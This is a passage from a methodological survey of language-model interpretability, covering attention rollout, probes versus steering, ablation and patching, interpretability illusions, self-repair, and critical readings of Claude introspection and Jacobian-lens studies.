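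Most of the early evidence came from classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, but similar problems arise in models that generate text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, attention was nearly the same whether the model failed or succeeded. The forbidden word got 1.1% and "Do not" got 0.6% when the model failed, compared with 1.2% and 0.6% when it succeeded. Someone who looked only at the failures would have seen support for the plausible explanation that the model fails because it attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "Do not".

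### What a column contains after three layers

The most important finding for probe heatmaps is that attention mixes information across positions, so the vectors in the column above a word gradually come to carry information about the surrounding text.

Take "She lied." as three tokens in a left-to-right model. Suppose that "lied" always gives 40% of its attention to "She" and 60% to itself, while the full stop gives 20% to "She", 60% to "lied" and 20% to itself. "She" can attend only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, approximate the mixing by treating each new vector as half old vector and half attention:

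A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W holds the attention weights, and the identity matrix I stands for the old vectors. After one layer, the full stop's vector is 10% "She", 30% "lied" and 60% full stop. The second layer combines the mixed vectors in the same proportions. The vector at "lied" is already 80% "lied", so the share of "lied" at the full stop becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. Abnar and Zuidema call this repeated multiplication attention rollout.

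| Full stop's vector | "She" | "lied" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| After layer 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After layer 2 | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| After layer 3 | 34% | 44% | 22% |

Suppose a deception probe scores "lied" at 10 and the other tokens at 0 before the first layer. If its scores mix in the same proportions, the score at the full stop rises from 0 to 3, then 4.2, then 4.4, while the score at "lied" falls from 10 to 5.1. The heatmap would seem to show deception growing at the full stop and fading at "lied", the only word that mentions it.

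Rollout accounts for the mixing only roughly. It leaves out the feed-forward networks and the changes that attention makes to the vectors it copies. In a left-to-right model, it also exaggerates the influence of the earliest tokens, because every later position can draw on them. This is partly why the share of "She" grows in the table, and Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for it.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that could attend in both directions and predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. It replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, this effect had a correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Raw attention did well only in the first layer (0.69), before much information had mixed between words. On a small version of BERT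 trained to judge sentiment, neither method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.13. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the evaluation used no standard of importance independent of the network and compared rollout with no established method other than raw attention.

### How much of the word remains

Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT using gradients rather than attention weights. They estimated each input token's share of the influence on each later vector. A token's share of the influence on the vector at its own position had a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the original one in 30% of cases.

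They could still identify most of the tokens. They trained a linear map from each layer's vectors back to the input embeddings and looked for the closest match in the same text. Even in the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would have been under 2%, well below 10.7%. A probe can therefore find the word in its own column, but the column also contains much about other words.

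Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *LLMs Explain't*. They tried to study abstraction with established methods, hoping to find attention heads that link a word such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially. They concluded that the vectors no longer correspond to individual words and that attention between two positions is not evidence of a relation between the words at those positions.

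Their caution about attention is justified, but a falling cosine similarity does not show that the word's identity has been lost. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues also found that identifying words by their nearest original embedding became less and less accurate after layer 4, while the trained map continued to work. The model may have encoded the identity in different directions, which cosine similarity with the original embedding would not detect.

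Abdelhalim and colleagues' other attention result is harder to explain away. They shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, but the maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no numbers, so it is unclear how similar these maps were to the originals. As with the saliency maps that persisted after randomisation, a sensible-looking pattern was not evidence that the method had found what its users wanted to find.

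### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive large attention weights even though the model uses little or no information from them. The weights in each row must sum to one, so a head still has to distribute its full weight across tokens when none of them contains useful information.

In BERT, one such token is the separator that marks the end of a passage. Earlier researchers had found that it receives a lot of attention in the middle layers but that this attention seems to do nothing. To explain this, Brunner and colleagues split the attention weights into a part that affects the head's output and a part that cancels out, and called the first part effective attention. The peak at the separator disappeared from the effective attention, and so did a sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12.

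In an attention map, a sink can look like the most important token in the text. A probe heatmap is computed from vectors, not attention weights, so a sink does not automatically appear bright. But sinks often have massive activations, so they can still produce a bright stripe. In a left-to-right model, a stripe over the first token can't reflect anything in the rest of the text.

### Summaries stored on punctuation

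Punctuation marks can also hold a lot of information. *Nugget* (2023) notes that delimiters may attract attention because they summarise the text before them, since a model has to understand a passage to predict where it ends. *SepLLM* (2024) uses this deliberately by training each token to attend only to its neighbours, the first few tokens and the separators. The model therefore has to condense each stretch of text into the comma or full stop that follows it.

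Ordinary models do something similar with sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes prompts such as "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads read the sentiment directly from "great" and "loved". Others copied it to the second "movie", and the final position also read it from there. In a separate test on real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from removing it at the commas alone.

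To test which tokens store context, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. In every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined, the reconstructions were most accurate from punctuation and words such as "the", and among the least accurate from nouns. They also deleted punctuation from the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9%. Deleting common function words lowered it to 36.5%. The deletions are weaker evidence than the reconstructions because they also change the meaning of some questions and make the text unlike the training data.

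A reader who expects each column to describe its own word can make two mistakes. They may dismiss a bright comma as noise, or leave punctuation out of the plot, and so miss a position that the model relies on. They may also place an event at the comma when its cause came several words earlier. A matched pair of texts can help distinguish a comma that summarizes earlier words from one that is bright regardless of the text. If changing "great" to "awful" changes the score at a later comma, the comma's vector carries information about the earlier word.

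## Intervening on the direction the probe reads

A probe may detect from the activation at a comma whether an earlier word was "great" or "awful", even if no later layer uses that information. Only an intervention, which changes the activation, can show whether a later layer uses it.

### Properties that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can find a property even when it doesn't help with the task the model was trained on. Their models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then trained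 probes on each model's sentence vectors to distinguish past from present tense.

For a recurrent network that averaged its word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 82.79% with past-tense training and 82.93% with ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. For telling singular subjects from plural ones, the corresponding figures were 78.81% and 79.53%. The relevant verbs and nouns in the probes' test sets did not appear in their training sets, so the probes had not simply memorised them.

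Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which the researchers had taken from a model trained on other text. When they started from random embeddings and used the full dataset, accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. But a trained model can also retain information the task doesn't need. In an artificial task, a model judged whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance, though less well in models with smaller vectors.

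These were small models, each trained for one task. A general language model needs tense for some texts and not for others, so a probe's accuracy is even weaker evidence of whether the model is using tense in the text a heatmap shows.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Let v be the concept direction, scaled to length one. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation, ablation removes whatever lies along v, and patching replaces that part with its value from another run:

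steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v·h)v

patching: h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v

Here α sets the steering strength, and h* is the activation at the corresponding token and layer in the other run. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the score is 3. Suppose the score in the other run is 8.

| Intervention | New activation | New score | What a change in the output establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
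| Steering, α = 2 | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 | Later computation responds to this direction |
| Ablation | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | The original output depended on the value along this direction |
| Patching | (8, 4) | 8 | The difference between the two runs along this direction is enough to change the output |

These conclusions need a comparison, because any large enough change to an activation will disturb the output. The first comparison is a change of equal size in a random direction. For steering, this means adding a random vector of length α. For ablation, it means computing h′ = h − (v·h)r, where r is a random unit vector, which moves the activation as far as the real ablation does. Removing the activation's own component along r would usually be too small a change for a fair comparison, because that component is almost zero. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*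 (2026) applies the same principle to whole blocks of a vision model.

A vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter control than a random vector, since later layers may ignore most random directions. If adding a "weather" vector makes the model lie as often as adding an equally long "deception" vector, the effect has little to do with deception. For patching, a useful control is to take the value from a run with different wording but the same concept, which should leave the answer unchanged.

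The researcher should also check that the intervention changed the intended property and little else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls the first quality completeness (C) and the second selectivity (S), and combines them:

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these metrics on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a validation probe to measure the properties before and after the intervention. The probe that supplied v can't be used for this check, because the formulas determine its new score in advance.

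Another problem with ablation is that a score of zero may not mean the concept is absent. Suppose that true statements score 10 and false ones 8. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such interventions on one scale, where 1 is the text's own value, 0 is the midpoint between the text and its matched partner, and −1 is the partner's value. Setting the score to zero is then a dose of −9 for the true statement and +9 for the false one, and both end up looking far more false than an ordinary false statement. Setting both scores to 9 would remove the difference without leaving the normal range. Strong steering can also leave that range, so reports of steering results should give the strength relative to ordinary variation.

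### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test whether BERT's predictions depend on the properties that probes find in it. After a single projection, a new probe can often still find the property along other directions, so they trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier could do better than always giving the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT's last layer still predicted the right word. The input included each word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

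As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
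| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a property can be easy to decode from the last layer without being needed for the prediction made there.

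The positive results vary in strength. The result for the 12-class parts of speech is the clearest, because removal lowered accuracy by 32 points and the random control lowered it by only about 4. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, so the procedure had probably not destroyed much else. The result for dependencies is much weaker. Removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model, and returning the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%.

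The effect also depended on the word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed part-of-speech information, its accuracy at predicting words such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy for nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. A researcher who measured the effect on nouns alone might have concluded that BERT hardly uses parts of speech.

### A dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x from its input to its output through three hidden units:

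hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

The third unit carries the signal. The first also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero in normal use.

The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the two hidden units that normally contribute nothing to the output. Its score is 0.71 for an input of 1 and 3.54 for an input of 5, so it tracks the input perfectly. Patching the score from the input-5 run into the input-1 run adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units, which changes them from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

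The third unit still contains 1, so the patch has not affected the path that the network normally uses. The patch changed the output because the disconnected unit differs between the runs and the dormant unit can affect the output. Patching either of them alone would have left the output at 1. Ablating v is just as misleading. With an input of 5, it changes the units to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output to 0, which makes v look essential.

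The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John at a shop that breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about which name comes first, that later heads use it to pick the right name, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to have as large an effect as possible when patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong one disappeared:

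| What they patched | Inside the feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the feed-forward part, removing the disconnected component of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and patching all the dimensions helped the correct name slightly. In the residual stream, all three patches gave similar results. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions inside the feed-forward part have no effect on the output, so many such combinations are possible. The researchers could even find an effective direction inside the feed-forward part after replacing its weights with random numbers.

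Dormant pathways have been linked to an older puzzle about editing facts. Researchers can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by changing one layer's weights, and this works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. If an edit can activate a dormant pathway, its success does not show where the model stores the fact.

### Was it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the training method that Makelov and colleagues used. They mainly argued that the test for a disconnected part can also reject a direction that the network really uses. In the tiny network, the obvious such direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Part of it is disconnected in the mathematical sense, because some combinations of the second and third units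 cancel in the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives the full change to 5. The misleading direction gives the same result, because what remains of it points the same way. With or without rescaling, the test does not single out the honest direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions.

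Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Intervening on the direction in the feed-forward part changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpreted this as a failure to find anything. They noted that the correct name's lead can shrink by half without any change in behaviour, for example when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters because several parts of a model often contribute to one decision. Wu and colleagues objected that, in the experiments on facts, each direction had been trained and tested on a single pair, so it might not work for any other.

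Both sides agreed that the residual stream contains a direction for the order of the names, and that directions with a large disconnected part are probably common, but they disagreed about what such directions mean. Wu and colleagues regard them as a fact about how the network distributes information. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that so many feed-forward layers contain real signals that happen to cancel. The random-weights result supports Makelov and colleagues on this point, because a direction that works without the layer's learned weights can't show what the layer learned.

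Most probe heatmaps are safer in this respect because they use the residual stream and a direction trained on labels rather than one trained to change the output. Comparing the effect of patching along the direction with the effect of patching the entire activation is still a quick check.

### Self-repair

The opposite error is to conclude that a model doesn't rely on a feature because removing it has little effect, when later layers have compensated for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They found that replacing a layer's output usually lowered the score of the model's top answer by less than the layer had directly added to it. After they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's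 score lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

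Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling alone. Suppose the final vector has 6 units along the answer's direction and 8 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so the answer's share after rescaling is 0.6. Removing a head that supplied 3 of the 6 units would lower the share to 0.3 if the length stayed at 10, but the length also falls to about 8.5, so the share is 0.35.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the rest is not a reaction to damage. If one component adds 1 to a score and a later one always subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons carried just over half of the effect in each model. When the researchers changed that signal gradually, 68 of 81 later directions responded in proportion, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. This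 is good evidence that, on one task, later directions offset the signal even when nothing has been removed, though the researchers chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity.

A weak ablation result is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unused. The researcher can also measure the direct effect by holding later components at their original values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first and then looks for others that have become important. Similar tests can help when the model can get the same information for its answer from several tokens.

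### Choosing the cells

The brightest cells are not always the best place to intervene. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word in BERT's input, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only toward the last layers. It is better to intervene at every layer and to include some dim cells at similar depths. If the dim cells matter just as much, the colour does not show where the model uses the information.

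Ablating a single cell can also remove too little. If a researcher ablates a concept at one token in layer 20, attention in earlier layers may already have copied it to other tokens, and later layers can rebuild it. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no words masked, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A more thorough test is to ablate the whole bright patch, using each layer's own direction, and then smaller parts of it.

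Some of what a cell contains may also be temporary. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so most of the content survives. The corrections were most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation. At those tokens, a direction that matters at one layer should also be tested at the next few.

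A strong effect at one cell does not show at which layer the model computed or used the concept. Suppose layer 12 writes a concept into the residual stream and layer 20 reads it. Patching the concept after any layer from 12 to 19 will change the answer, so an effect at layer 16 does not mean that layer 16 computed or used the concept. Steering is even less informative about timing, because it can introduce a concept at a layer where the model would not normally have it.

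Patching a direction at several points can narrow down where its signal comes from. In GPT-2's task with the two names, Wu and colleagues patched the direction for name order at several points around layer 8, at the last token. The patch changed the answer as intended in about 11% of cases just before the layer, 48% at its attention output and 69% just after it. This is good evidence that attention in layer 8 brings most of the signal to the last token. But layer 7 showed a similar trend, and a search for one direction could miss an earlier form of the same information.

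## Two recent readings of Claude's activations examined

Two studies of Anthropic's Claude models used plots by layer and token to look for concepts that a model represents but doesn't write. In the first, the researcher told the model which word to think about and then looked for that word in its activations. The second introduced the Jacobian lens, which ranks every token in the vocabulary at each cell of the plot. Later replications of parts of both studies on open models support some of the interpretations better than others.

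### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in a second prompt told them not to think about the word. In both cases the models were supposed to write only the sentence.

To get a vector for each word, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The score of each token in the copied sentence was the cosine similarity between the token's activation and the word's vector.

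In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way up, "aquariums" scored high at some tokens when the model was told to think about it. When the model was told not to, the scores were only slightly above zero. Lindsey found the same difference, averaged over many words and sentences, in every Claude model in the study. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed toward the end. Lindsey concluded that models have some ability to control their internal representations when instructed to.

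The design rules out several simpler explanations. Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so its presence can't explain the difference between them. The token plots also show scores for unrelated words as a baseline. To check whether a negative phrase lowers the score by itself, Lindsey tried pairs that only mention the word, such as "I often think about" and "I don't often think about". The gap in these pairs was much smaller or absent.

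Suppose the average cosine is 0.02 for unrelated words, 0.05 when the model is told not to think about the word, and 0.11 when it is told to think about it. The 0.06 difference between the two prompts reflects the instruction. The remaining 0.03 above the baseline occurs with both prompts and could come entirely from the word's presence in them. A reader who saw only a plot of the "think" prompt would attribute all 0.09 to the instruction.

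The heatmap does not support any claim about a particular token. In 16 randomly chosen examples, the scores often peaked sharply, but Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in where the peaks fell. The vectors may also represent something narrower than thinking. They came from the moment before the model starts to talk about a word, so a high score could mean "about to discuss aquariums". Lindsey acknowledged that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

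There is also no evidence that the model used the representation. In a separate experiment, Lindsey added a word's vector to the activations at the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked the model which word it was thinking about. At the right layer and strength, Opus 4.1 often named the added word and could still repeat the sentence. This shows that the vector can influence a later answer when added at a strength Lindsey chose. The smaller amounts that arise when a model follows an instruction may have no such effect, and in Opus 4.1 they had faded to the baseline by the last layer.

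### The same experiment on 14 open models

A 2026 replication used Lindsey's words and sentences on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters. Lindsey's plots by layer compared the scores with zero, but the average cosine with an irrelevant vector need not be zero. The replication made its baseline stricter in this respect by calculating a 95% confidence interval for the scores of unrelated words, such as "umbrella", at each layer.

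The "think" scores were above this baseline in all 14 models. The "don't think" scores were close to it, though often slightly higher. As in Claude, the gap generally appeared in the second half of the layers and was much smaller when the prompt only mentioned the word.

The Gemma results depended on centring, because massive activations dominated the raw cosines. The replicators subtracted the average activation over 50 prompts that asked only for copying and contained none of the words the models were told to think about. The other two model families did not need centring.

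Lindsey had found larger gaps in older and less capable Claude models. The replicators tested whether the gaps varied with model size in the open models. To put the gaps on a common scale, they divided each word's gap at its peak layer by the standard deviation across sentences. A gap of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02 then counts the same as a gap of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.04. They also searched the same 19 relative depths in every model, because a deeper model would otherwise have had more chances to produce a high peak. They found no clear trend in Qwen or Gemma, but each family had too few models to rule one out.

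Since the effect appears even in a model with 270 million parameters, the replicators doubt that it involves metacognition, in which a model represents its own thoughts. They favour a simpler explanation that Lindsey had already proposed. Some attention heads probably copy a little of every earlier word to later positions. An instruction to think about a word could mark its tokens as worth attending to, so that these heads copy more of it. An instruction not to think about the word could make them copy less. Lindsey suspected that models learn this because people often tell them which topics to write about.

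The replication makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a small model can show the effect through a simple mechanism while a large one does something more complex. One test would be to block attention from the copied sentence to the word in the prompt, as Geva and colleagues did with the subjects of factual questions.

Lindsey had also distinguished "silent" representations, which fade by the last layer, from "motor impulses", which persist there. Both patterns appeared in Qwen3-14B, where "mirrors" faded but "denim" persisted. The Qwen and Gemma models still had a high probability of copying the sentence correctly, so even a strong score in the last layer did not mean the model was about to output the word.

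The experiment still shows a reliable difference between two instructions, in many models and with good controls. A fair caption would be "The model represents aquariums more strongly when told to think about them." The caption "The model is deliberately thinking about aquariums here" adds an intention and a location that the experiment did not establish.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. It scores the whole vocabulary at once, whereas Lindsey had to choose a word before looking for it. Like the logit lens, it uses the model's final step for converting activations into word scores, but it first corrects for changes in how the model encodes information between an early layer and the last one.

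The correction is a Jacobian, a table showing how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For layer l,

J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l)

where L is the last layer and t′ is either position t or a later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The lens then computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l)h))

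where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token.

For example, suppose activations have two entries, and W scores "rain" by the first and "soccer" by the second. At layer 20, the model stores "soccer" in the first entry, giving the activation (3, 0), and later layers swap the two entries. Without the norm and softmax, the logit lens gives 3 for "rain" and 0 for "soccer". The Jacobian turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), which gives 0 for "rain" and 3 for "soccer".

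Each token has its own direction at each layer, as with a probe, but the direction comes from effects on the model's output instead of labelled examples. A high score means adding slightly more of this direction would, on average over many texts, make the model more likely to output the token now or later. It does not mean that the model will output the token or is using the concept in this text.

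### Pinning a word

Gurnee and colleagues' viewer lists the top tokens at every position and layer, and a user can pin any token to see a heatmap of its rank across them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" ranked high as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" also ranked high until the last few layers, where the lens showed the next word of the output instead.

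The viewer makes it easy to choose words after seeing the results. A 60-token text read at 25 layers, the number the researchers typically sampled, has 1,500 cells, and their top-ten lists contain 15,000 entries. Pinning one word hides how many others could have been chosen.

Gurnee and colleagues describe several limitations of their own:

- The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all.
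- It gives a list of concepts without showing how they relate. A cell with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not say what has eight legs.
- Some top tokens make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.
- Roughly the first third of the layers gives noisy readings, and it is unclear whether the model has nothing to report there or the lens cannot read it.

Several bright words can also stand for one idea. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 lens directions are typically active at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out that some of these may be facets of a single object or scene.

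### Swapping a spider for an ant

The best evidence for the lens comes from interventions. In one, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation at every token and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

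They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap led Claude Haiku 4.5 to give the answer that fit the replacement in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to do so in 70% each.

The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers at various layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if the model identifies the spider before it retrieves the number of legs.

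In a further test, the researchers made vectors without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. They then split each vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value. The lens therefore seems to find a small part of the activation that strongly affects these answers.

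### The same bright word, used and unused

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a word can be equally visible in two tasks and affect only one of them. The model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of them. The researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
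|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. A heatmap of "Spanish" would have suggested that the model relied on the concept in all four tasks, but the swap affected only the first two. The model must have used other information about the language to continue the passage.

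Dark cells can mislead as well. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it was keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens unless the question required the model to state the length or do something further with it.

### 21, 42, 49

Arithmetic allows a stricter test of timing, because the problem determines which words to track. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has intermediate results of 21 and 42 and an answer of 49. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the three numbers rose in rank together through the early part of the middle layers and separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

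The late appearance of 49 is weak evidence by itself, since the lens usually switches to the next output token in those layers. The order of 21 and 42 is more informative because the model outputs neither. The researchers also patched activations and found that the numbers affected the calculation at the depths where the lens had shown them. They got the same bands with concept vectors made from average differences in activations, so the order does not depend on the lens. The boundaries between the bands are less certain because the plots include only some of the model's layers.

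Since the researchers also knew the expected order beforehand, this comes close to what a claim about onset requires.

### "Damn"

The paper's most striking picture has much less support. Gurnee and colleagues repeated Lindsey's task with their lens, telling Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence. The lens showed both "bridge" and "damn". Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

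Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure to suppress a thought. Their comparisons show that the words depend on the instruction and the later training, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the words depend on failure. The forbidden concept surfaced in nearly every trial with these prompts, so there were hardly any successes for comparison. An instruction not to think of something might evoke the idea of failure whether or not the model obeys it. A better test would use prompts where suppression works about half the time and check whether "damn" appears mainly in the failures.

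The lens also raises a question about Lindsey's experiment, because just mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. Lindsey's mention-only pairs compared positive phrases with negative ones, which tests the difference between their scores but not how high both scores are. Much of the score in a "think about" heatmap may therefore come from the word's presence in the prompt.

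### Nanda's review

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) wrote that the evidence convinced him that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He was less sure about its finer properties.

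With two colleagues, Nanda also built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. He says that the core claims replicated, but the individual experiments varied:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, both for readings and for swaps |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Naming an item the model has thought of | Weak but positive effect of swaps |
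| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Facts with an intermediate step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

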